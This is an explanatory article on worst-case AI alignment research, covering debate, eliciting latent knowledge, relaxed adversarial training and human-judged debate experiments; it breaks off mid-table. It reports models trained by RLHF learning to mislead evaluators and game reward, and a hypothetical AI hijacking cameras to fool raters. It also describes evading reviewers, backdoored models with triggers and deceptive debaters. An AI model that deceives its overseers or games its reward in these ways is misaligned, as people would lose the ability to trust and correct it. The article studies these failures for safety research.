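# From worst-case theory to experiment in AI alignment: debate, eliciting latent knowledge and relaxed adversarial training

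## What worst-case alignment research asks for

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend. Most of this work is experimental. Researchers train a model, look for bad behaviour and change the training. Between 2018 and 2021, a small group of researchers, first at the AI company OpenAI and later at the nonprofit Alignment Research Center (ARC), also worked on theory, looking for training methods that would work even on a capable system that deceives the people training it. Researchers have since turned three of the group's proposals, debate, eliciting latent knowledge and relaxed adversarial training, into experiments on people and language models. All three respond to a weakness in how developers ordinarily train AI systems.

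### Training on human approval

The ordinary method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's outputs, and developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict those ratings. They then adjust the original model until its outputs score well with the reward model. This works because people can often recognise good work that they cannot produce. For example, someone who cannot do a backflip can still tell a good one from a bad one.

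In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) asked what happens when a person cannot judge an answer even after seeing it, because it is too hard to follow or its flaw is too subtle. In *Core views on AI safety* (2023), which sets out its research strategy, the AI company Anthropic uses a chess analogy that applies here: a grandmaster easily spots a novice's bad moves, but a novice has little hope of spotting a grandmaster's. When a person cannot judge the answer, their ratings measure how good it looks, so training on those ratings makes outputs look better. The model can then raise its measured reward by exploiting errors in the judge or the reward function instead of doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking.

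Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured the effect on real evaluators. They applied RLHF to one small language model that answered questions about long passages and to another that wrote programs. Evaluators then judged outputs from before and after the training, with three minutes for an answer and ten for a program. Approval rose by 6.0 or 9.4 percentage points on the questions, depending on the reward model, and by 14.3 points on the programs, while correctness barely changed. Under one of the reward models, the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1%. Without being told to mislead anyone, the models learned to invent or cherry-pick evidence and to write less readable programs that passed the evaluators' simple tests. The study shows that ordinary training is enough to produce the effect, but the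 size of the effect may not carry over to other systems, since this is one study with models of about seven billion parameters and evaluators who had little time.

### Right on average, wrong where it matters

Suppose a system makes a million decisions and gets 99.9% of them right, which leaves a thousand errors. Suppose also that a hundred of these decisions are critical, meaning that an error would cause irreversible harm. If the errors fall at random, the expected number of critical errors is 100 × 0.001 = 0.1, and the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5%.

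If an opponent chooses where the thousand errors go, they will use a hundred of them to get every critical decision wrong. Raising accuracy to 99.99% cuts the risk from random errors to about 1% but does not help against the opponent, who still has the hundred errors needed. Spot checks also would not distinguish the 99.9% system with random errors from the one with chosen errors. An inspector who draws a thousand decisions at random should expect about one error from either system, and will probably draw no critical decisions.

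The inspector measures average-case performance. A worst-case guarantee is a claim that a method works for every system meeting stated assumptions, including one that behaves as badly as those assumptions allow. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) still holds to a rule that forbids the inspector's inference. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, by one of its researchers, says that one should never assume that unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour. Under this rule, low error on a hundred random inputs does not justify a conclusion about the average error.

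For methods in which someone accepts or rejects claims, the guarantee requires both soundness, meaning that the procedure does not accept false claims, and completeness, meaning that true claims can be successfully defended. Either is easy to achieve alone, since a judge can be perfectly sound by rejecting everything or perfectly complete by accepting everything. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, soundness deteriorated.

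In *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*, alignment researcher Buck Shlegeris distinguishes problems that involve an opponent from those that don't. If ten clever reviewers check a misaligned AI's proposed actions, the AI will search for a harmful action that all ten miss, so blocking some of its options achieves little. But gradient descent, the algorithm that adjusts a network's parameters during training, is not optimizing to produce a deceptive model. If half the models it might find were aligned, developers would have an even chance of getting one, so the risk in training depends on how common bad models are. Shlegeris admits that he had been confusing the two cases himself.

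He also gives a reason to make worst-case assumptions even when there is no opponent. Cryptographers assume that someone is eavesdropping on every message because a scheme that is secure against an eavesdropper also works when nobody is listening.

Good average performance is sometimes enough, and Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the debate paper and later founded ARC, worked out when in *Low stakes alignment*. Let ρ be the largest loss a single decision can cause, k the number of decisions made before retraining can use new data, and T the total number of decisions. He aims to keep the total loss, compared with an aligned system, to at most the order of ρk√T. A hundred times as many decisions then bring only ten times the loss, so the loss per decision shrinks as the system runs. He argues that a good training objective plus constant retraining should achieve this, though the proof covers only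 convex loss functions (bowl-shaped ones, where every local minimum is a global minimum), and neural networks do not have those.

The bound is also useful only if ρk, the damage possible before retraining catches up, is small compared with everything at stake. A system that could seize control of its own retraining would break that condition with one decision. Low stakes per decision also do not make a situation safe if the objective is bad. Christiano describes a world that deteriorates in thousands of small steps, none of which people understand.

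### How much time there will be to learn from errors

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) wanted more than good average performance. They wanted methods that work however far developers scale up their models and whatever those models learn. They feared that a method suited to human-level AI might fail soon afterwards, when systems begin to outsmart people in important domains. Earlier systems might give no clear warning, and fast progress could leave no time to devise a replacement. They also suspected that the harder standard might make research easier, because researchers can test an idea against a simplified example without waiting for an experiment.

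Anthropic and OpenAI both put more weight on observation. Anthropic argued that there are too many possible systems, failures and remedies to survey by theory alone, and that theorists risk focusing on problems that never arise while missing ones that do. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* presents artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across cognitive tasks, as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. On that view, developers make the next system safe by learning from how the current one performs in use. Fortune (2025) reported that Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, objected that the post inclined the company towards releasing models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger.

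*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) states the premise most exactly. It assumes "approximate continuity", meaning that general capability does not make large jumps as developers add computing power, data and research effort in the usual way. If this holds, developers can test their methods as they go, and the methods need not be robust to arbitrarily capable systems. But the assumption relates capability to those inputs and explicitly not to time, so if AI systems take over AI research, many modest steps could still happen within a few months.

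Experience so far provides some evidence for the empirical side. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures that the company's tests had missed and that staff noticed only during limited internal use of a model. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests and safeguards, and then restored access. Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, wrote in *Alignment is not solved* that fairly simple interventions had made successive models much better behaved during 2025. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* quotes another researcher, Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who thinks developers can fail many times and learn from it, because he expects no single new model to gain a decisive advantage. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) is less reassuring, arguing that models become more aligned as they become more capable,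 but not by enough to match the higher stakes.

Leike himself calls the present "easy mode", because researchers can still read and understand what models produce. He thinks nobody has yet solved how to align systems whose actions people cannot follow, and he warns that automated research may leave little time to do so. The two camps agree that observed failures teach a great deal, but disagree about whether people will be able to see the failures that matter, and see them early enough. The RLHF experiment suggests they might not see them, since its evaluators got worse at spotting errors as training went on.

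### The builder and the breaker

ARC looks for possible failures without waiting for them to happen, using a game with two roles that one researcher can play alone. The builder proposes a training strategy. The breaker describes a world in which the strategy might fail, including how the AI works inside and how the people supplying the training data reason. The builder then says what the training ought to produce in that world, and the breaker describes a bad result it could produce instead. The builder may reply that the breaker's world is impossible or that training would in fact find the good result. The breaker needs a new world if this reply succeeds, and the builder needs a new strategy if it fails.

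Christiano goes through several rounds of the game in *My research methodology*. In one, the builder proposes a strategy based on human feedback. An AI predicts what cameras would show after each possible plan, people rate the predicted videos, and the AI carries out the plan with the best rating. The breaker supposes that the AI understands the world better than the raters do. Some plan might then involve quietly taking over the cameras and showing a fiction more pleasing than any real future, and the AI would choose that plan because of its high rating. Christiano thought this fairly likely to happen eventually but did not know when or whether it would. His uncertainty hardly matters in the game, since a plausible story of failure is enough to rule the strategy out.

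A story about how a strategy fails can also turn out to be impossible. He objected to a different strategy by imagining an AI that predicts the world by simulating it atom by atom, then noticed that the computer would have to simulate itself in full detail, which is a contradiction. He dropped that story but kept a weaker version, in which the AI merely reasons in concepts unfamiliar to people. The builder's strategy also loses if it makes the AI uncompetitive with one trained without safety measures, because developers would then have a strong reason not to use it.

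The game mostly establishes negative results. One coherent counterexample refutes a strategy's claim to work in every case, and a counterexample that defeats many strategies shows where the difficulty lies. Failing to find a counterexample proves much less. The best outcome Christiano foresaw was a convincing argument for safety, though not a proof, plus years of failed attempts to find a hole in it. He put the chance of finding a strategy that survives at 25–50%. The game cannot show how often a failure would occur in practice or how much computation a safe method would need. Researchers would have to measure whether it needs 1.01 times as much as an unsafe method or 101 times.

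Critics of this approach find its imagined AI systems unrealistic, since real networks are messier than anything a breaker can describe. Christiano replies that an alignment method that fails on simple reasoning is unlikely to work on more complex reasoning. That is a fair answer for a method meant to work everywhere, but only experiments can show whether real networks have regularities that a less general method could exploit. He also concedes that nobody can fully specify a story about the world, whereas in ordinary theory a computer scientist can specify every edge of a troublesome graph.

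### From proposals to experiments

In debate, two AI systems argue for competing answers and a human judge, who may be unable to answer the question alone, picks the winner. Irving and colleagues base the proposal on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, and they support it with a theorem about perfect players. They call the theorem an analogy and leave experiments to determine whether debate works with human judges.

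Eliciting latent knowledge is the problem of getting a model to report facts that it represents internally but that its overseers cannot see. Many experiments look for these facts by training a probe on the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while processing an input. A probe is a small classifier that can be trained, for example, to tell true statements from false ones.

In ordinary adversarial training, an adversary searches for inputs on which a model fails, and developers then train the model on those inputs. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022) reports an attempt to make a text filter highly reliable in this way. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* addresses the worry that a model could perform well throughout training and still behave unacceptably on some later input. The relaxed version lets the adversary describe a class of inputs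 without having to produce one.

None of these could go straight into a laboratory. To get results, researchers made substitutions, and each one changes what a result can mean:

- Trained networks, or sometimes people, replace ideal players. The debate theorem assumes players who never miss the best argument. When a real debate ends in the wrong answer, the honest side may simply have argued badly, and when it ends in the right one, the liar may have been incompetent.
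- Hidden information replaces superior ability. Experimenters give the debaters a text or an image that the judge cannot see. A judge in that position can still follow an argument once a debater reveals the relevant piece, whereas a judge facing a much more capable system may not follow it at all. Time limits do a similar job, as with the three-minute evaluators of Wen and colleagues.
- Benchmarks replace "all cases". A benchmark samples some inputs and reports an average, so it has the inspector's problem: a good score leaves open where the remaining errors lie.
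- Planted misbehaviour often replaces the natural kind, because researchers need examples whose labels they know. Wen and colleagues tested one probing method both ways, scoring it by AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a random positive case above a random negative one (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). On a model deliberately trained to write flawed code when it saw a trigger, the method reached 0.993. On the misleading outputs that ordinary RLHF had produced, it did no better than chance.

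## The debate game and its complexity theorem

Debate is for judges who cannot tell whether an answer is right even after seeing it. A second AI system, as capable as the one that gave the answer, looks for a flaw in it and explains the flaw to the judge. That explanation may also be flawed, so the first system can reply, and the exchange continues until it reaches a point the judge can settle.

### The rules of the game

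Irving and colleagues describe the basic version in five steps:

1. Two debaters, here called Alice and Bob, receive a question.
2. Each states an answer. They may give the same one.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. A human judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, following an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing."
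5. The game is zero-sum, meaning that whatever one debater gains the other loses, and each learns to maximise its own chance of winning.

The game is meant to provide a training signal. Developers would have a model play against a copy of itself many times, much as AlphaZero learned Go, and adjust it to favour the answers and arguments that win. After training, they could ask the model a question and take its opening answer without holding a debate. The rules don't require either debater to lie. A debater may answer that the question is too hard, but has to defend that answer against an opponent who disagrees.

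Suppose the question is where the judge should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one side no longer expects another statement to change the judge's mind.

This exchange leaves out nearly everything relevant to choosing a holiday. The full case for an answer is a tree in which every argument branches into all possible replies, and a debate follows one path through it. That path is evidence about the whole tree only if both players choose their moves well, because then a missing reply suggests that no good reply exists. Keeping to one path also requires some unusual rules. A debater who abandons a line of argument for a new one loses, and refuting one of the opponent's points is enough to win. Irving and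 colleagues expect that some judges will struggle with the second rule when the opponent's other points are emotionally convincing.

Irving and colleagues regard their central claim, that lying is harder than refuting a lie, as an empirical matter that could turn out differently in different settings. If it is true, they hope for three further things:

- At every Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither player can improve by changing alone, both debaters try to tell the truth as convincingly as possible.
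- Self-play can get close to an equilibrium and stay there.
- The resulting debaters are about as capable as AI trained without safety measures, so developers lose little by using debate.

The central claim does not guarantee any of these. A game can have an honest equilibrium that training never finds.

### Easy to solve, easy to check, and harder

The theoretical support for debate comes from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory needed to solve them. Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a fast but limited computer program, H, and give the debaters unlimited computing power. They ask which questions such a judge can settle.

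"Fast" here means polynomial time: the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length n, such as n² or n³. For n = 100, n³ is a million, whereas 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰, far too many steps for any computer. Four kinds of yes-or-no problem matter for the theorem:

- **P** contains the problems that a program can solve in polynomial time, such as whether a given number is prime.
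- **NP** contains the problems whose "yes" answers have a short proof that a program can check in polynomial time. It may be hard to colour a map with three colours so that no neighbours match, but it is easy to check a finished colouring.
- **The polynomial hierarchy** adds objections and replies. At its second level, the answer is "yes" if some proposal survives every possible objection. Higher levels allow more turns, but always a fixed number.
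- **PSPACE** contains the problems that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Perfect play in a board game with a limited number of moves is an example.

Each class contains the ones before it, and complexity theorists generally believe that each is strictly larger.

Each statement in a debate adds a quantifier, either ∃ ("there exists") or ∀ ("for every"). If Alice makes one statement x, she can win when some x persuades the judge. If Bob can then reply with y, she needs an x that persuades the judge whatever y he chooses.

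| Statements | When Alice can win | Class | Comparable training method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | H(q) | P | Imitating the judge's own answers |
| 1 | ∃x H(q, x) | NP | Reinforcement learning on the judge's approval |
| 2 | ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) | Second level of the hierarchy | Two-turn games |
| n, fixed | ∃x₀ ∀x₁ … H(q, x₀, x₁, …) | Level n of the hierarchy | n-turn games |
| Polynomial in the length of q | The same pattern, with a longer chain | PSPACE | Debate |

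RLHF corresponds to the NP row, since it can reward a correct answer reliably only if the judge can check it.

The theorem covers the last row. For any problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge for which optimal play, in a debate with polynomially many statements, gives the right answer. The proof takes two lines because it relies on the textbook result that every PSPACE problem is equivalent to a chain of alternating quantifiers followed by a polynomial-time check. That chain is also the condition for Alice to have a winning strategy. If the true answer is "yes", she can win whatever Bob does, and if it is "no", Bob can win whatever she does, so the ideal game is both complete and sound.

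PSPACE is also the limit of what this game can decide. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues explain in *Writeup*, an account of work at OpenAI in late 2019, that a program can find the winner by searching all possible debates, using only about as much memory as one transcript takes up.

### A dispute about prime numbers

Irving and colleagues illustrate the theorem with a judge who can add numbers and test a single number for primality, but cannot count all the primes in a large range. For example, if Alice claims there are 12 primes up to 32 (there are 11), she must say how many lie in each half of the range, and Bob picks the half he disputes. They repeat this until one number is left.

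| Range in dispute | Alice's claim | True count | How Alice divides her claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–32 | 12 | 11 | 6 in 1–16, 6 in 17–32 |
| 17–32 | 6 | 5 | 3 in 17–24, 3 in 25–32 |
| 25–32 | 3 | 2 | 1 in 25–28, 2 in 29–32 |
| 25–28 | 1 | 0 | 0 in 25–26, 1 in 27–28 |
| 27–28 | 1 | 0 | 27 is prime, 28 is not |

The judge tests 27, finds that it is 3 × 9, and declares Bob the winner. Alice could not have avoided this once she had made a false claim, because her two figures must add up to her claim, or the judge will notice. But the true figures add up to the true count, so if her claim is false, at least one of her figures is false too, and Bob can choose that half. If she had said 11 at the start, she could have given true figures throughout, and Bob could not have successfully disputed any of them.

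Narrowing 32 numbers to one took five halvings, because 32 = 2⁵. For the primes up to 2¹⁰⁰, a range of about 10³⁰ numbers, it would take a hundred. The judge would check a hundred sums and test one number, whereas the best direct method Irving and colleagues knew of needs very roughly 2⁵⁰ steps, or about 10¹⁵.

Halving also explains why the theorem covers all of PSPACE. A program with s bits of memory has at most 2ˢ possible states, so if it ever stops, it stops within about 2ˢ steps. Alice claims that the program outputs "yes" and writes down its state halfway through. Bob disputes one half, Alice gives the state at the midpoint of that half, and after about s rounds they disagree about a single step, which the judge can check.

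*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) calculates how few bits of the transcript the judge needs to read. After the debate, Alice writes out every step of the computation the judge would have done to reach a verdict. Bob points to one step he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. If the computation uses m logic gates, the judge reads log₂ m bits to find the gate and three more to check it. The paper gives around 20 bits for a million-bit question, which is roughly the minimum for any problem in which every input bit matters. If the number of gates were the cube of the question's length in bits, the formula would give about 63. Both numbers are small, but a human judge would also have to understand what those bits referred to.

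A single AI system can also convince a polynomial-time judge of any true answer to a PSPACE problem, by a theorem from 1992. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) explains why a second, competing system is still useful. The one-system theorem works for problems with precise mathematical definitions. Human judgement is a black box, meaning that developers can ask a person for a verdict but have no formula for it. The theorem fails once computations may consult a black box, but with two competing systems, a weak judge can still check such computations efficiently.

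### What the theorem assumes

The guarantee has four conditions, and real debates are unlikely to meet any of them fully:

- **The debaters have unlimited computing power.** Bob wins the dispute about primes because he knows the true count in every range. Later theorems relax this condition.
- **They play optimally.** The result describes the best possible play and does not show that training will find it.
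- **The judge is a fixed program that never makes mistakes.** The theorem also lets the designer choose a different program for each problem, while human judges come with whatever abilities and biases they have.
- **Statements have definite meanings.** When Alice describes the halfway state, the description must fit in the transcript and specify one state exactly.

The theorem's guarantee depends above all on optimal play. Evan Hubinger extended the analysis to other alignment proposals in *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*. He points out that the judge cannot verify the answer to a hard PSPACE problem and has to trust it because the players are optimal. A commenter on his post objected that physical machines presumably cannot solve problems outside P efficiently. If so, nobody can build optimal debaters for the hardest problems, and a safety argument that assumes optimal play does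 not cover the debaters people build.

Another commenter replied that this takes the complexity classes too literally. The classes describe how difficulty grows with problem size, whereas a person has fixed limits. People can solve a small logic puzzle from a class that is hard in general, but nobody can multiply a trillion numbers by hand, even though that problem is in P. Knowing what happens at the optimum is still useful, just as engineers trust a learning algorithm more if it provably works under ideal conditions. This is a good reason to try debate, but the objection still rules out using the theorem as a worst-case guarantee for real systems.

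Irving and colleagues meant the theorem only as an analogy and do not expect practical machine learning to solve all of PSPACE. They draw from it the lesson that a weak judge need not limit what a strong system can learn to do.

### The proposers' own worries

Many of Irving and colleagues' doubts about debate concern the judge. People show belief bias, judging an argument by whether they already agree with its conclusion rather than by its logic. If Alice opens with a falsehood that the judge already believes, Bob's refutation may depend on premises that both debaters accept but the judge rejects. Irving and colleagues think debate works above some level of judging ability, but they don't know whether people reach it. They suggest taking majority votes, giving more weight to better judges, training judges, and finding out which questions people cannot judge reliably. Skilled debaters would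 also learn to influence the judge's bias, which helps only if the bias is easier to reduce than to exploit.

A judge may also fail to understand the debate. Suppose Alice claims that the first error in a proof thousands of pages long is in a particular lemma. The dispute might narrow to one inference about mathematical objects the judge has never heard of. A judge who knows basic logic can sometimes check that an inference is valid without knowing what its terms mean, but a debater might hide a flaw in a step that only looks logical. Irving and colleagues would accept a debate that ends in an honest admission of ignorance, but warn that successful lies could be disastrous.

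The halving method also works poorly for some questions. It works for simulations that always unfold the same way, but if each step involves chance, Alice can pick a series of individually plausible events that together are extremely unlikely. No single step is wrong, so Bob has no error to point to. Arguments that combine many pieces of weak evidence pose a similar problem, because a debate examines only one piece closely.

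Training could go wrong even with a good judge. Two debaters might learn to be honest, then forget how to expose lies because they no longer meet any, so that one of them could start lying again and win. Real systems will also play only approximately optimally, and Irving and colleagues had no solid argument that nearly optimal debaters would be nearly honest. Debate also doesn't address inputs unlike those seen in training. In OpenAI's announcement of the proposal, Irving and colleagues describe debate as a way to get a training signal for complex goals and leave the robustness of those goals to other methods.

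### Questioning earlier copies of a debater

Barnes and colleagues found a problem with the condition about definite meanings while running debates between people on physics questions. One debate was about an iceberg with a large air bubble inside, floating in a tub of water. The dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and displaces more water, so the tub overflows. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, it does displace more water, but that doesn't make the tub overflow. If it means the ice and the air together, displacing more water would make the tub overflow, but they don't displace more. The debater could switch between the two meanings depending on which step the opponent challenged, and the opponent had too little space to explain the trick.

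Their remedy is cross-examination. Bob may question a copy of Alice saved just after she made her statement, before she knew which step he would challenge. He asks whether "the iceberg" includes the air, then challenges whichever step her answer makes false. If copies give different answers, he shows the judge the contradiction.

In the theoretical version, cross-examination lets debate handle computations whose states are too long to write in the transcript. Without it, Alice can describe the halfway state only vaguely. After a few rounds, exponentially many ways of filling in the details may fit the first half of the computation, and exponentially many others may fit the second half, even if none fits both. Bob then cannot tell which half to dispute.

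With cross-examination, Bob can ask copies of Alice from the start of the game for any single bit of any state. These copies have not seen the later debate, so they cannot adapt their answers to it. If they answer consistently, Alice has in effect committed in advance to an enormous table of answers. Bob is a copy of the same model, so he can predict the whole table, find a wrong step and steer the debate to it. Only a few bits are then in dispute. If Alice stands by them, the judge can see that the step breaks the rules of the computation. If she changes one, Bob quotes an earlier copy that contradicts her.

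This extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, the class of problems whose "yes" answers have proofs that may be exponentially long and take exponential time to check. Alice's table is such a proof, and nobody has to write it down. *MIP\* = RE* recounts a similar earlier result, that a polynomial-time verifier can check any problem in NEXP by questioning two provers who cannot communicate with each other. Separated copies of a debater also resemble a team whose members have different information. Demaine and Heroor (2014), in *Algorithmic Lower Bounds*, place team games of that kind in NEXP when the number of moves is bounded.

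The extension also needs the stronger assumption that Bob can predict how Alice would answer, but even identical models may spend their effort on different things. One suggested fix is to let each debater see the other's activations. Barnes and colleagues raise a deeper problem with the incentives. A debater benefits from being unpredictable to its opponent, which is a copy of itself, and also from giving the same answers as its own earlier copies. They compare this to two teams of two playing rock-paper-scissors, where all four players are identical and teammates must choose the same move without any private signal. They think such a game has no equilibrium, in which case training would have no stable strategy to settle on, honest or otherwise.

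## Human-judged debates on images and reading passages

Irving and colleagues designed debate for AI systems that reason better than the people judging them. In 2018 AI was still weaker than people at most tasks, so nobody could test this directly. They suggested giving the debaters an advantage in knowledge instead, by hiding information from the judge and limiting how much of it the debaters can show. Researchers call this information asymmetry, and the best-known experiments with human judges rely on it.

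They also assigned one debater in advance to be honest and the other to lie. In the original game both debaters may tell the truth, and many people would do so because they prefer to. That would be a good outcome, but it wouldn't test whether honesty beats lying. With fixed roles, experimenters can count how often the honest debater wins. If the honest debater beats every liar, honesty is the best strategy even for a debater that only wants to win.

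### Six pixels of a handwritten digit

The first experiment used a neural network as the judge and involved no people or language. Irving and colleagues trained the network on MNIST, a standard collection of small white-on-black images of handwritten digits, to recognise a digit from six of its non-black pixels chosen at random. It was right 59.4% of the time. In the debate, two players see the whole image and each names a digit. They then take turns revealing one non-black pixel until the judge has six. They cannot lie about a pixel but can choose pixels that mislead. The judge then picks whichever of the two named digits fits the pixels better.

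Naming a digit at the start is a form of precommitment, and Irving and colleagues also tried the game without it. In that version, the liar wins if the judge picks any wrong digit, so the liar can steer the judge towards a 3 or an 8 depending on what the honest player reveals.

| Pixels shown | Judge's accuracy on random pixels | Debate without precommitment | Debate with precommitment |
|---|---|---|---|
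| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

With six pixels, debate without precommitment gained 15 points over random pixels, and precommitment roughly doubled that gain. Precommitment helps because an honest player who knows the lie can use three pixels to show where a 5 differs from an 8. Otherwise, those three pixels have to rule out nine other digits. To win an image, the honest player still had to beat all nine possible lies in separate games. The dispute about prime numbers works on the same principle, because Alice has to state both her figures before Bob chooses which half to attack.

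Most of the lies that still succeeded claimed that the digit was an 8 or a 9. A 5 was particularly easy to pass off as an 8, and a 4 as a 9. The honest player could have refuted these lies by revealing black pixels where the false digit needs a stroke, but the rules allowed only non-black pixels. Some of the remaining errors would therefore probably disappear if players could also reveal black pixels.

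The players were search programs that tried 10,000 continuations before every move and could query the judge during the search. This comes close to the optimal play that the PSPACE theorem assumes. The experiment does not show that training would produce such players, or that a person would judge as the network did.

### One pixel of a cat

Irving and colleagues tested debate in ordinary language, with people as the two debaters and the judge. The debaters see a photograph of either a cat or a dog. The judge sees a blank canvas, on which the debaters can draw rectangles to indicate parts of the photograph. Each debater may reveal only one pixel during the whole debate.

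Suppose the photograph shows a cat, and Bob has to argue that it shows a dog. Alice draws a small rectangle and says that its centre is the cat's green eye. Bob cannot accept that, but he also cannot safely deny that the spot is green, because Alice could reveal the pixel. He says instead that the dog is playing in grass and the green is a blade of it. Alice replies that grass would also be green at the top or bottom of the thin rectangle. Bob now has to explain those places too, and each explanation has to fit everything around it. Eventually they disagree about a particular pixel and Bob has no plausible reply left, so Alice reveals the pixel and wins.

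A debater seldom needs to reveal the pixel before then. If Alice lied about a colour, Bob could win by revealing that pixel, so if he doesn't, the judge can assume he agrees with her. A single piece of hard evidence can therefore support a long series of verbal claims.

Irving and colleagues built a website for the game and reported that lying was extremely difficult if the debaters knew how to play. But they had played it only informally, gave no count of games or wins, and left a proper experiment for later. They also acknowledged that someone could accept the result for cats and dogs and still doubt that debate would work on complex moral questions, where the judge may start with a mistaken conviction.

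### Arguments about stories that judges could skim

OpenAI's later debates between people used physics questions. The next tests of hidden information came from a group centred on New York University, which used long stories instead of images. The questions came from QuALITY, a multiple-choice set mostly about science-fiction stories of around 5,000 words. Readers with unlimited time get its hard questions right, but most readers get them wrong after 45 seconds with the story, so a hurried judge is unlikely to find the answer in the text.

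Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, hired 14 professional writers. Each writer argued for an assigned answer, right or wrong, in at most 500 characters plus one to three snippets from the story, and earned a bonus whenever a judge chose that answer. The judges were 194 online workers who could open the story but had only 90 seconds per question, too little time to read it properly. Depending on the question, they had the story alone, the story and the snippets, or the story, the snippets and both arguments. They did worst with the story alone and best with the snippets but without the arguments.

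In a follow-up survey, a quarter of the judges said they mistrusted the arguments. Parrish and colleagues suspected that the format was the cause. Each writer had argued for one answer without replying to the other side, so nobody had pointed out the flaws in the opposing case, as debaters are supposed to do.

They tested this explanation a few months later in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), with new writers rebutting the existing arguments. They also used better judges, the top 16 of 32 from a pilot, and gave them up to five minutes per judgment. Judges who saw the snippets, arguments and counter-arguments chose correctly 72.2% of the time and wrongly 20.7% of the time, and otherwise abstained. With snippets alone, they chose correctly 74.8% of the time and wrongly 17.5% of the time. The difference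 was not statistically significant. When the researchers changed the payments so that judges did better to abstain unless they were at least 75% sure, the ratio of right to wrong answers was 4.9 in both conditions.

Bad writing does not seem to be the reason, since the researchers rated a sample of the arguments on a ten-point scale and the average was above 7. Arguments for correct answers scored higher than those for incorrect ones, but this did not help the judges, possibly because the snippets and five minutes with the story had already given them most of what they could use.

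### Debaters who had read the story and judges who had not

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), judges saw none of the story except what the debaters quoted. The 19 participants, 12 of them from New York University's debating team, served as both debaters and judges. A debater could write up to 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 of quotation that the software verified as genuine. One round could therefore reveal at most about 1.8% of an average story. The judge could ask questions, gave a probability for each answer after every round, and decided when to end the debate.

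The judge's score was log₂ p − 0.05t, where p is the probability the judge gave to the correct answer and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue. This rewards honest probabilities and penalises prolonging the debate. A judge who says "50–50" at once scores −1. After continuing twice, a judge who is 90% sure of the right answer scores about −0.25, while one who is 90% sure of the wrong answer scores about −3.4.

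Michael and colleagues compared debate with consultancy, in which one expert argues for an assigned answer that is correct half the time. The consultant got twice as much space per turn, so the judge could see as much text as in a debate. They intended consultancy as a worst-case version of RLHF, where a person also faces a single capable system and cannot tell whether it is defending something false.

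Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies. Debates also took fewer rounds, averaging 2.7 against 4.0 for consultancies. The average score after a consultancy was −1.24, worse than judges would have scored by answering 50–50 at the start. Dishonest consultants fooled them 40% of the time. The evidence for the ten-point gap in accuracy is modest (p = 0.04), and the comparison was not fully randomised. Debates began in February 2023 but consultancies only in June, and the group of debaters changed over those months.

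Judges made mistakes for different reasons in debates and consultancies. In 46% of the wrong verdicts after debates, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence, and in a third the judge had ended the debate before either debater could respond to the judge's latest reasoning. After consultancies, the most common problem, found in 52% of the mistakes, was that a dishonest consultant had withheld the key evidence. Michael and colleagues expect errors to become less common in debates and more common in consultancies as debaters and consultants become more skilled. However, skill would also help the dishonest debater, and they concede that their debaters may have missed a winning dishonest strategy.

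With GPT-4 in place of the human experts, debate's advantage over consultancy disappeared, and judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. GPT-4 quoted less than half as much of the story as people did, and it was bad at lying. Judges were right 87% of the time when a GPT-4 consultant was lying and only 74% when it was honest.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) did find an advantage for debate with model debaters. They had a newer GPT-4 model, GPT-4-Turbo, write 16 versions of each argument, and a second model, standing in for the judge, picked the most persuasive. Debates ran for three rounds and at most 900 words, and software marked which quotations really came from the story. Human judges reached 88% accuracy with debate, 78% with consultancy and 60% without help. Model judges reached 76% with debate,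 54% with consultancy and 48% without help.

Khan and colleagues also varied how persuasive the experts were, using model judges. As debaters became more persuasive, judges became more accurate, because debaters with the correct answer gained more than those with the wrong one. With consultants, those arguing for the wrong answer gained more, and judges became less accurate. The debate result is the best support in these studies for the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, since the researchers selected arguments only for winning, not for truth. But the experiment covered a limited range of persuasive skill and used models that developers had already trained to be honest. Khan and colleagues say it is unclear whether the result would hold for deceptive models.

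### What changed between the failures and the successes

The later studies do not overturn the earlier ones, because they compared debate with something else.

| Study | What the judge had besides the debate | Comparison | Difference in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, with counter-arguments | Five minutes with the story | Snippets without arguments | −2.6 points |
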